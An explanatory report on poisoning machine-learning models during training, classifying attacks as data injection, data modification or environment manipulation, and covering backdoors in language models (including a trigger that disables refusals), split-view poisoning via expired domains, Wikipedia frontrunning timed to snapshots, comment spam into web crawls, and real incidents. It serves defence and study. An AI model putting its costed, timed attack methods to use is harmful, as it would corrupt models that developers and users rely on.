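# Data injection, data modification and environment manipulation: three ways to poison a model during training

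## What training-time poisoning is

Training-time poisoning means interfering with what a machine-learning model learns from to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The first known example dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers poisoned spam filters in 2008 and have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors, language models and other systems.

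Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; several campaigns that sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and an attempt to confuse VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, with near-copies of one ransomware program. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so the attackers could see the product before sending poisoned data.

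### Learning from labelled records

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. In supervised learning, it learns the categories from records that each pair an input with a label, such as a message marked "spam" or "legitimate". The training algorithm uses a loss function to measure how far the model's predictions are from the labels, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error. The trained classifier can then label messages that were not in its training data.

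A simple spam filter only counts words. Suppose its training data holds 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and "invoice" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate. This rule comes entirely from the training data, so if the data is misleading, the algorithm can work exactly as designed and still arrive at a bad rule. A neural network has millions or billions of weights instead of word counts, but it depends on its training data in the same way.

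### The stages of language-model training

A large language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs in stages, each using different data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one openly released model family, which makes it a convenient example.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a document, and the document contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from the web. Its developers then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a stage on long documents.

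The result can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Olmo 3's developers trained the model directly on such pairs. Another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The preferences often come from paid workers. Anthropic, for example, says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it hires workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers.

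In Olmo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates part of its own training data. It attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution, and a checker (a program or another model) scores the attempt. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy consumption, describes this work as split between a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model on them.

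The later stages are short. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. But the later data directly shape how the model answers users, so a small data set can have a large effect.

The stages also differ in who can poison them. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), anyone who can publish on the web may get text into a pretraining set, but poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline. Manual review can't solve this, because there is more pretraining data than people can scrutinise, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out. Planted text still has to be picked up by the crawl and pass the developer's filters before a model learns from it.

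### Learning from experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment rather than from a fixed set of labelled records. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls each step a transition and writes it as the tuple (s, a, r, s′).

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The process has five parts:

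- The states are the situations the agent can be in. The robot has two, high battery and low battery.
- The actions are its choices in each state. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), are the chances of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. Searching on a low battery may leave the battery low, or may run it flat.
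- The rewards are +1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue a robot with a flat battery.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

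G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy follows from the five parts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high 80% of the time and low otherwise, a search that starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and γ is 0.9. On a high battery, the robot should search. On a low battery, it should recharge, because recharging is worth about 15.3 units of return if the robot follows the best policy afterwards, compared with 14.7 for waiting and 14.0 for searching.

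A real agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to learn from experience. Many algorithms keep that experience in a replay buffer, which *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (2020) defines as a stored list of (s, a, r, s′) records. The algorithm draws on the buffer repeatedly as it improves the policy. The buffer is therefore training data, much like the spam filter's messages, except that the agent's own actions helped to produce it.

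*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward. The same scheme applies to a language model in training. The state is the task and the text so far, an action is the next piece of text or a call to a software tool, and the reward is the checker's score.

### Poisoning and other attacks

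Many well-known attacks on AI systems target the finished model rather than its training. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong. Researchers have used such inputs to make vision systems read stop signs as speed-limit signs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read while working for someone else. The model may follow them because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

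Neither attack changes the model's weights, so the model behaves as before once the altered sign or malicious page is removed. Poisoning changes what the model has learned, so it can affect inputs the attacker never touched, and deleting the poisoned records after training does not by itself repair the model. The same web page can be prompt injection if a deployed assistant reads it and follows its instructions, and poison if a crawler collects it and a later model trains on it.

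An attacker with deeper access can leave the data alone and edit the model's weights or the code that trains it. Vassilev and colleagues call control of the parameters "model poisoning" and list control of the source code as a separate capability. They describe one attack in which the attacker manipulates only the random numbers used in training, which makes the model worse at chosen categories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, adds the case of a customer who outsources all training to a dishonest contractor. The customer's data may be clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. A training run therefore needs protection for the training system as well as data checks.

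### What the attacker wants

Some attackers try to make the model worse on everything, until its owner can no longer use it. Security researchers call this an availability attack, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* calls it indiscriminate poisoning. It is the easiest kind to notice, because accuracy falls on ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that an attacker who only supplies wrong labels may need to control a large percentage of the data.

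Other attackers want the model to make one specific error. A fraudster might need a filter to pass a particular message, or a malware author might need a scanner to clear a particular file. In this attack, called targeted poisoning, the attacker does not need to alter the input when the model is used, because the model has already learned to get it wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so testing will not reveal the problem unless the test set happens to include the target.

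A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels to a category of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that category. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists subtler triggers, including particular words, whole sentences and a style of writing. In a language model, a backdoor can do more than produce a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a trigger word switched off a model's refusals altogether.

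Unlike the other two goals, a backdoor requires a way to get the trigger into the finished model's input. This constrains the attacker if only trusted staff can submit inputs, but hardly matters for a public chatbot. The advantage for the attacker is that the model passes its ordinary tests, because they do not contain the trigger.

### Three ways to poison

An attacker can pursue these goals by adding records, by altering records, or by changing the world that an agent learns from.

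Injection adds attacker-made records to the training data and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Someone who wants to sabotage the word-counting spam filter could send it 50 junk messages that all contain the word "invoice". The filter's operator correctly labels them as spam. The word now appears in 52 of 150 spam messages, or 35%, compared with 20% of legitimate ones, so the filter starts to count it as evidence of spam, even in legitimate messages.

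Data modification changes the contents of records that are already in the data or on their way into it. A person with write access to the stored messages could change the labels on a few dozen scam emails from "spam" to "legitimate". The data set would stay the same size, and the spam filter would learn to let similar scams through.

Environment manipulation changes the world, simulator, tools or tasks in which an agent learns, so that accurately recorded experience teaches the wrong behaviour. Suppose the can-collecting robot trains in a simulator, and an attacker alters the simulated battery so that a search on low charge drains it completely 5% of the time instead of 50%. Every record in the replay buffer still matches what happened in the simulator. But searching on a low battery now returns about 17.8 units there, compared with 16.8 for recharging, so the robot learns never to recharge.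 In the real office, starting from a low battery, that policy returns about 10.4 units, while the right one would have returned 15.3.

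## How to tell the three strategies apart

The three strategies differ in what the attacker can change. An attacker who can add records to the training data, but not change the others, can inject data. One who can change records that came from other people can modify data. One who can change the simulator, tools or tasks that an agent learns with can manipulate its environment, even without access to the replay buffer.

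For the formal definitions, let D be the data that the developer would have gathered without the attack, and suppose it holds n records.

- Injection turns D into D + P, where P is a batch of k attacker-made records. All n original records survive, and the poisoning rate is k/(n + k).
- Modification replaces k of the records in D. The data set still holds n records, but only n − k of them are originals, and the poisoning rate is k/n.
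- Environment manipulation turns the decision process M into a different process M′. The agent gathers its experience in M′, so each record is a true report of a false world. The poisoning rate is the share of time steps in which the altered part of M′ is at work.

Deleting records belongs with modification, because both require the same access and destroy original records. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, describes poisoning as inserting, editing or removing data points.

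The access needed for injection is usually the easiest to get, because changing existing records normally means breaking into the developer's database, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out. The paper notes one exception, in which people alter data to stop others from training a model on it.

An attacker's control over labels does not determine which strategy they are using. Vassilev and colleagues list a limit on label control separately from control of the training data, and a clean-label attack can use either injection or modification.

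### Where the categories come from

An early version of the distinction was based on how much of each record the attacker controls. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described two models in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the insertion model, the attacker has complete control of a few records. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any number of records, but only to a limited degree. They used the insertion model for a spam filter and the alteration model for a detector of unusual network traffic.

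Neither model matches today's categories exactly. The insertion model also lets the attacker replace existing records, so it covers some modification. In the traffic attack, the attacker sent extra traffic through a network. When this raised average volumes by 10%, the detector missed 28% of denial-of-service attacks, up from 3.67%. The detector measured the extra traffic correctly, so the attack resembles environment manipulation more than modification, although the detector was not an agent.

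The three-way list goes back to a short passage in the survey by Papernot and colleagues. They wrote that an attacker can insert inputs into the training data (injection), alter the data directly (modification) or, in reinforcement learning, change the environment. They treated tampering with the learning algorithm itself as a separate category, "logic corruption". They gave the environment one sentence and no example, perhaps because nearly all the poisoning research they found concerned classifiers. The survey's diagram of attackers' capabilities, as published in 2018, ranks injection as weaker than modification and logic corruption as the strongest, but does not include the environment.

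Later surveys mostly dropped environment manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) lists logic corruption as the third strategy, alongside data injection and data modification, and defines the strategies by what the attacker can access. An attacker who injects data has no access to the existing data or the algorithm, while one who modifies data has full access to the existing data but none to the algorithm.

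*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft that drew on both surveys, defines data injection as adding inputs without changing the features or labels of the original data. It uses "data manipulation" for what this report calls modification, and divides it into changes to labels and changes to inputs. It also separates direct poisoning from indirect poisoning, in which an attacker who can't reach the processed data tampers with the raw data instead. It includes reinforcement learning among the possible targets but doesn't list changing the environment as a technique. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with an early version of its present taxonomy.

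*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes logic corruption as modifying the model's "learning environment", which confuses an attack on the algorithm with an attack on the environment it learns from. The two attacks require different access, and checking the training code would catch only the first.

*The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), the first detailed treatment for reinforcement learning, names two strategies for manipulating training. Injection inserts records into the agent's experience memory, which changes the distribution of its observations. Modification changes the contents of real experiences, for example by disturbing what the agent sees. The paper treats manipulation of the environment as a suitable technique for injection. Such attacks were hypothetical at the time, since the paper's table of published work lists none that changed the state of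 the environment during training.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy starts from what the attacker controls. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, a limit on control of labels, and the ability to query the model. Control of the training data covers both inserting and modifying samples. Rewriting a simulator does not fit neatly into any of the six, because control of the source code refers to the learning algorithm and the libraries it uses.

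Specialists in reinforcement learning disagree about what counts as an attack on the environment. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists reward poisoning, action poisoning and poisoning of the environment's dynamics separately. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts changes to rewards as environment poisoning, although it describes work by Rakhsha and colleagues that analyses rewards and transitions independently. A reader comparing results therefore has to check what each attacker changed.

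### Whether the environment deserves its own category

Behzadan and Munir have a good reason for treating environment manipulation as a kind of injection. A learning algorithm learns from the records in its buffer and has no access to the simulator's code, so it will learn the same policy from two buffers that hold the same records, however the records got there. Injection often begins in the outside world too. When a saboteur sends junk mail to a spam filter, the filter's records accurately describe messages that were really sent.

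In the spam example, the attacker writes the messages and so decides what the new records contain. An attacker who alters a simulator instead changes the rule that produces records, and the agent produces them. Which records appear depends on what the agent tries, and new ones keep appearing for as long as training continues.

In an unaltered simulator, 100 searches by the can-collecting robot on a low battery would run the battery flat about 50 times. If an attacker wanted the data to show a risk of 5%, data modification would require changing 45 of the 100 stored records. Data injection would require adding 900 records of searches that ended safely, since 50 failures in 1,000 searches is 5%. Environment manipulation would require changing only one number in the simulator.

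The strategies also differ in how a developer can recover. If the developer can identify the injected records, deleting them restores the clean dataset D. With environment manipulation, D never existed, because the agent gathered its experience in the altered environment. The developer has to repair the environment and collect the affected experience again.

Comparing the replay buffer with the simulator's logs won't reveal environment manipulation, because the two will agree. Watching for a sudden change in the data is less useful than it would be for a classifier because, as Behzadan and Munir note, an agent's exploration changes the distribution of its training data anyway. The developer has to compare the simulator with a trusted copy or with the real world.

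The two-way scheme is adequate for studying how an algorithm responds to a given set of records. Someone protecting a training run also needs the third category, because the simulator, tools and tasks need their own access controls and checks.

### Why a flipped label counts twice

Injection and modification also differ in how many records the attacker must add or change. Suppose a spam filter groups similar messages into regions and labels each region by majority vote of its training records. In one region, 60 training records are marked "spam" and 40 "not spam", so the filter treats new messages of this kind as spam. The attacker wants the filter to treat them as "not spam" instead.

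To overturn a 60 to 40 vote for "spam", an attacker who injects data has to add 21 records marked "not spam", which makes the vote 61 to 60. An attacker who changes labels has to flip only 11 records, which makes it 51 to 49. Fewer are needed because each flip removes a vote for "spam" and adds one for "not spam", closing the gap by two, while an added record closes it by one.

Changing a label takes fewer edits because it both removes a "spam" vote and adds a vote for the other label. Deleting "spam" records only removes votes, so the attacker would have to delete 21 of them, leaving 40 votes to 39. Rewriting the text of "spam" messages so they fall into a different region would also take 21 edits. An attacker who can edit messages but not labels may therefore do no better per record than one who can only inject records.

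Poisoning rates can obscure the difference between how many records each strategy needs. Within the region, the 21 added records are 17.4% of the final 121, and the 11 flipped ones are 11% of 100, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than 2. If the region belongs to a data set of 100,000 records, the rates are 0.021% and 0.011%, and the ratio is close to 2 again. When comparing experiments, it helps to know both the number of poisoned records and the total used to calculate the rate.

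Real classifiers are rarely this simple. A neural network does not classify each region by a separate vote, and some records influence it far more than others. The example shows what an edit can do that an addition cannot, but we cannot use it to predict how many records a real attack will need.

### The same difference in learning theory

Statisticians have studied the additive case since the 1960s, when Peter Huber proposed what they now call Huber contamination. A share 1 − η of the data comes from an honest source, and the remaining share η comes from any source the attacker likes:

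contaminated source = (1 − η) × honest source + η × attacker's source

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that the attacker in the additive model can only add records and, in Huber's original version, must choose their source without seeing the honest data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that this version is equivalent to one in which the attacker sees the data first, so an attacker who studies the data before injecting still fits the additive model.

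*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) expresses the attacker's budget as a number of records. Given n honest records, the attacker may add up to nη/(1 − η). In the spam example, n is 100, so a budget of η = 1/6 allows 20 additions, enough for a tie.

The model for modification is "nasty noise", which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced in *PAC learning with nasty noise* as a generalisation of earlier models of learning from bad data. The attacker sees the whole data set, chooses a share η of the records and replaces them with anything. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes this attacker as able to add and remove points, whereas Huber's attacker can only add them. In the spam example, replacing 1/10 of the records is enough for a tie.

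In an older model, malicious noise, the attacker also replaces records, but they are selected at random, not by the attacker. For this reason, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, treat it as essentially additive. In the spam example, about 60% of the records lost at random would be marked "spam" and 40% "not spam", so the attacker would need about 17 replacements out of 100 to reverse the majority. That poisoning rate is almost the same as for 21 additions.

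These models give limits on how well any learner can do. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about a share w of all messages, and an attacker wants the data to support both equally.

- Under malicious noise, honest records about the disputed messages make up (1 − η)w of the data. The attacker can set a share η against them, so the two sides balance when w = η/(1 − η).
- Under nasty noise, the attacker flips half of the disputed records. That uses up the budget when w/2 = η, so w = 2η.

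In either case, the learner sees the same data whichever rule is true. If it always makes the same choice, it will be wrong about a share w of messages under one of the two rules. Blanc and colleagues give these same values, η/(1 − η) and 2η, as the lowest achievable error rates for learners that make no random choices. A learner that randomises can do better.

A developer who wants at least 90% accuracy in the worst case can tolerate an attacker who controls at most 9.1% of the data under malicious noise, or 5% under nasty noise. Papernot and colleagues quote only the malicious-noise limit, and describe it as covering an attacker who can modify a fraction of the training data. That limit is too high if the attacker can also choose which records to modify.

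A data set can be unsafe even below these limits. The limits concern overall accuracy, which a targeted attack or a backdoor hardly affects. They also apply to the best possible learner, which may take far too long to run.

Blanc and colleagues studied learners that must run in a reasonable time. If such a learner must also work for every possible mix of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder to handle than malicious noise, apart from a somewhat larger error. This is because removing honest records has the same effect as changing the mix of inputs, and the learner can already handle any mix.

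If the learner only has to work for one particular mix of data, the gap between adding records and replacing them can be arbitrarily large. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and an artificial learning problem in which part of the data encodes a secret key. If an attacker can only add records, the learner can detect any that contradict an honest record and treat that part of the key as unreliable. An attacker who replaces the honest record leaves no contradiction to detect. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether natural problems behave like this.

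They also found a large family of learners for which the gap is a factor of two. The output of these learners doesn't change if someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. A majority vote behaves this way, since one extra vote on each side leaves the margin unchanged. An attacker needs two additions to cancel an honest record and put a false one in its place, but only one replacement.

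Contradictory records can be evidence of injection, so they are worth examining before a cleaning step discards them or a majority vote cancels them out.

### Hard cases

When an attack seems to fit more than one category, it usually helps to classify it by the first thing the attacker changed. In reinforcement learning, it also helps to check whether the stored record matches what happened in the environment.

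An attacker who breaks into a replay buffer and inserts invented (s, a, r, s′) tuples is injecting data. Although the buffer stores the agent's experience, the attacker has added records to it without changing the environment. Overwriting stored tuples would be modification. Many buffers have a fixed size and discard their oldest records, so injected tuples can push out genuine ones. This is still injection because the attacker does not choose what the buffer discards, but the effect is close to malicious noise.

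Attacks on rewards are easier to confuse. If the environment issues a reward of −3 and the attacker changes it to +1 before it reaches the buffer, the attack is modification, and the environment's log will differ from the agent's record. If the attacker rewrites the checker so that it awards +1 in the first place, the attack is environment manipulation, and the log and the record will match. The agent receives +1 either way, so it can't tell the two attacks apart.

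Behzadan and Munir give the example of a self-driving car whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal makes the car record rewards that don't match its real position, so this is modification. The same rule applies when an attacker changes an action after the agent chooses it but before it takes effect in the environment, because the record then shows the chosen action instead of the one carried out.

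An attack that uses a web page can fall into any of the three categories. Some data sets are distributed as a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. Changing a listed page before the download, which security researchers call split-view poisoning, is modification because it replaces the contents of a record that was already on the list. Publishing a new page for a crawler to collect is injection. Changing a page that an agent visits as part of a training task is environment manipulation.

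The last case involves two models. Developers often record a capable "teacher" agent carrying out tasks and train a "student" on the traces. If an attacker plants a misleading page that leads the teacher to do something harmful, this is environment manipulation, even though the student learns from a fixed data set and never visits the page. The attacker wrote only to the teacher's environment, and the traces accurately describe what the teacher saw and did. The bad traces may look like injected records to the people training the student, but it would have been injection if the attacker had written the traces and uploaded them.

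An attacker can also combine strategies, for example by altering a simulator and then editing its logs. Each change then needs its own check, because each leaves different evidence:

| Strategy | What the attacker writes to | What stays intact | What evidence is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | The intake of new records | Every original record, and the environment | Extra records, often from unknown or untrusted sources; some may contradict honest records |
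| Modification | Records already in the data, or on their way into it | The other records, and the environment; usually the number of records too | Differences from an earlier copy, a stored checksum, the environment's log or a fresh labelling |
| Environment manipulation | The world, simulator, tools, tasks or checker | The recording process, so records match what happened | Differences between the environment and a trusted copy or the real world; changes in its version history |

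## Where an outsider can reach the training process

A developer can find entry points by listing everything a training run takes in (text, labels, ratings, traces, simulators, tools, tasks and checkers) and noting who outside the company can write to each item, and until when. Outside access usually ends when the developer saves a fixed copy. A page published in April can't affect a crawl that finished in March, but a simulator that downloads fresh code before every run stays exposed throughout training.

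| Point of entry | What an outsider can do | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Publish pages, or change and comment on existing ones | Injection or modification |
| Encyclopedia snapshot | Write a new article, or edit an old one just before the copy | Injection or modification |
| User feedback | Send messages and rate the answers dishonestly | Injection |
| Hired annotators | Write bad examples, or mislabel the developer's own | Injection or modification |
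| Bought data and traces | Invent records, edit real ones, or record an agent in a doctored environment | Any of the three |
| Public data sets | Contribute records, or change the files behind a list of addresses | Injection or modification |
| Simulators | Change the rules, prices or physics in shared code | Environment manipulation |
| Tasks from outside suppliers | Plant misleading material in a task, or supply a faulty checker | Environment manipulation |

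An outsider can also reach the training process through models that someone else has already trained. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### Split-view poisoning

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could gain that ability.

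The maintainers of many large image collections publish only web addresses and captions, which saves storage costs and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. This makes the collections vulnerable to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker who controls a listed site changes its images before developers download them. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses.

Control of a site can be cheap because domain names are leased. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve new files from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten data sets by looking up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains had hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of each data set's images, and the shares were highest in the oldest data sets.

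Some of those domains were not for sale or cost too much. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a small collection of celebrity faces, and 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 of its 408 million images. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60. New data sets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already lapsed when it was released.

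An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the list. The researchers therefore bought six domains from each data set and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the files they controlled for that data set and at least half of its requests were for those files. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

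They also tested the effect on an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The altered images never left the researchers' computers. They chose ten pictures and a false label for each, such as "apple". For each picture, they found 1,000 images that were hosted on cheap domains and had the false label in their captions, and replaced them with copies of the picture. Each set of copies made up 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the false label. The same method, with captions marked as unsafe, made an image generator's safety filter block nine of ten harmless pictures.

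Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, and its new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. The search was less thorough for LAION-400M, where the researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand of the more than four million domains that served at least one changed image.

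### Frontrunning

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and gives them regular snapshots instead. In a frontrunning attack, someone makes a false edit to an article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the live site within minutes, but they can't remove the edit from the snapshot.

The attacker has to predict when that will happen. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It worked through the articles in numerical order, in several parallel batches, and took nearly a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, published the start time, and the speed hardly varied from one snapshot to the next. This gives a simple estimate:

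predicted copy time = start of this snapshot + (article's last copy time − start of last snapshot)

If the program reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it should reach that article about nine hours into the next. The exact copy times are not public, but the researchers could narrow them down by checking which edits the last snapshot included. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy, on average.

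The researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia edit histories, without editing any articles themselves, and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that editors are unlikely to revert the change first. The researchers estimated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of false edits would get into the snapshot.

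That figure is more useful as the chance that any one edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. To poison that share, an attacker would have to vandalise every article, and Wikipedia would block them long before they finished. An attacker who targets only a few articles can improve the odds by trying again.

Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher success rate than English, and the highest rate was 25.3%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so the attacker can predict the timing more precisely. Data sets in these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

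### Comments on other people's pages

Split-view poisoning and frontrunning both require the attacker to know which pages will be in the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines a cruder method, in which the attacker posts comments on as many websites as possible and hopes that a crawler collects some of them.

The researchers checked 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, which publishes free copies of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They swapped planted text into saved copies of these pages and ran the copies through the tools that prepared Olmo 3's data. In 71.9% of cases the planted text survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. The quality and language filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training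 data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To place that many, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, and most attempts would fail because only 3.4% of pages take comments. An attacker who tried only pages that take comments would need about 6,300.

Both numbers are probably too low. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and anti-spam tools would have stopped. They also found that a similar method, placing text in online advertisements, fails completely for this kind of data set because Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load.

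The paper calls this method injection, and a comment does leave everyone else's words unchanged. But if a developer stores each page as one record, the comment changes a record someone else wrote, which makes it modification. The distinction is useful here because comparing the page with an earlier copy will show what was added.

### What maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten data sets. Six of the data sets now list each image with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

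The check is optional, and using it means losing a lot of data. CC-3M, a set of captioned images from 2018, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many sites had presumably just resized or recompressed their pictures, but that changes the hash just as an attack would. Three large data sets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

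Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies still described both attacks as viable threats in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They relied on the 2023 paper's figures, so their warning is not evidence of what the attacks would cost today. Domains keep expiring, so developers who download from a list without checking hashes are still vulnerable. The 2026 study found that current filters evaluate each page as a whole and don't separate the author's text from visitors' comments.

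### Real incidents

People have tried to corrupt AI systems outside the laboratory, but there is little public evidence that they changed what a model learned in training.

The most famous case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). The paper and NIST's taxonomy both attribute Tay's offensive tweets to data poisoning. But Tay would also repeat a user's words on request, which requires no learning. Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote at the time that attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but he didn't say what it was. It is therefore unclear how much of Tay's behaviour came from training.

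Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter. Google's Elie Bursztein reported in 2018 that they had made at least four large attempts to mislead the filter over the previous winter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". If they had also sent those messages, this was data injection with false labels. Bursztein did not report that the filter had become worse.

Propaganda sites are a more recent concern. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that its articles are meant for language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven cited the network's articles directly, which suggests that they found them through web search while answering. *LLMs grooming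 or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found false claims in only 5% of answers and concluded that chatbots mostly cited such sites when better sources were scarce. Neither study showed that the articles had affected training.

In one case, the publisher of a data set added the false records itself. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, regularly releases its posts for download. In August 2025, a user noticed that several files ended with an invented question and answer, including one pair about a database product that did not exist. The discussion that followed, *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, quotes the company as saying that it had added the posts to discourage reuse. Users suspected a trap for AI developers who train on the data without paying. According to the Internet Archive's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*,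 the practice began with the June 2025 release, and the December release appears to be free of it.

This was data injection, and nobody has shown that it affected a model. Two posts per site are easy to remove once someone has spotted them. But the publisher's checksum would not have caught them, because it only proves that a file is the one the publisher released, and that file contained the false posts.

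Organised attempts continued in 2026. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Search summaries draw on pages retrieved when a user asks a question, so a false page can cause errors in them even if no model has trained on it.

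### What governments and developers recommend

*AI Data Security* advises anyone downloading web data from a list to check hashes and discard files that don't match. It advises anyone using snapshots to accept only those that a trusted party has verified, and recommends that the organisations making snapshots copy articles in random order or hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

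A raw crawl has no trusted original to compare against. The agencies suggest using a crawled caption only if the same image and caption appear on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use crawled data for now.

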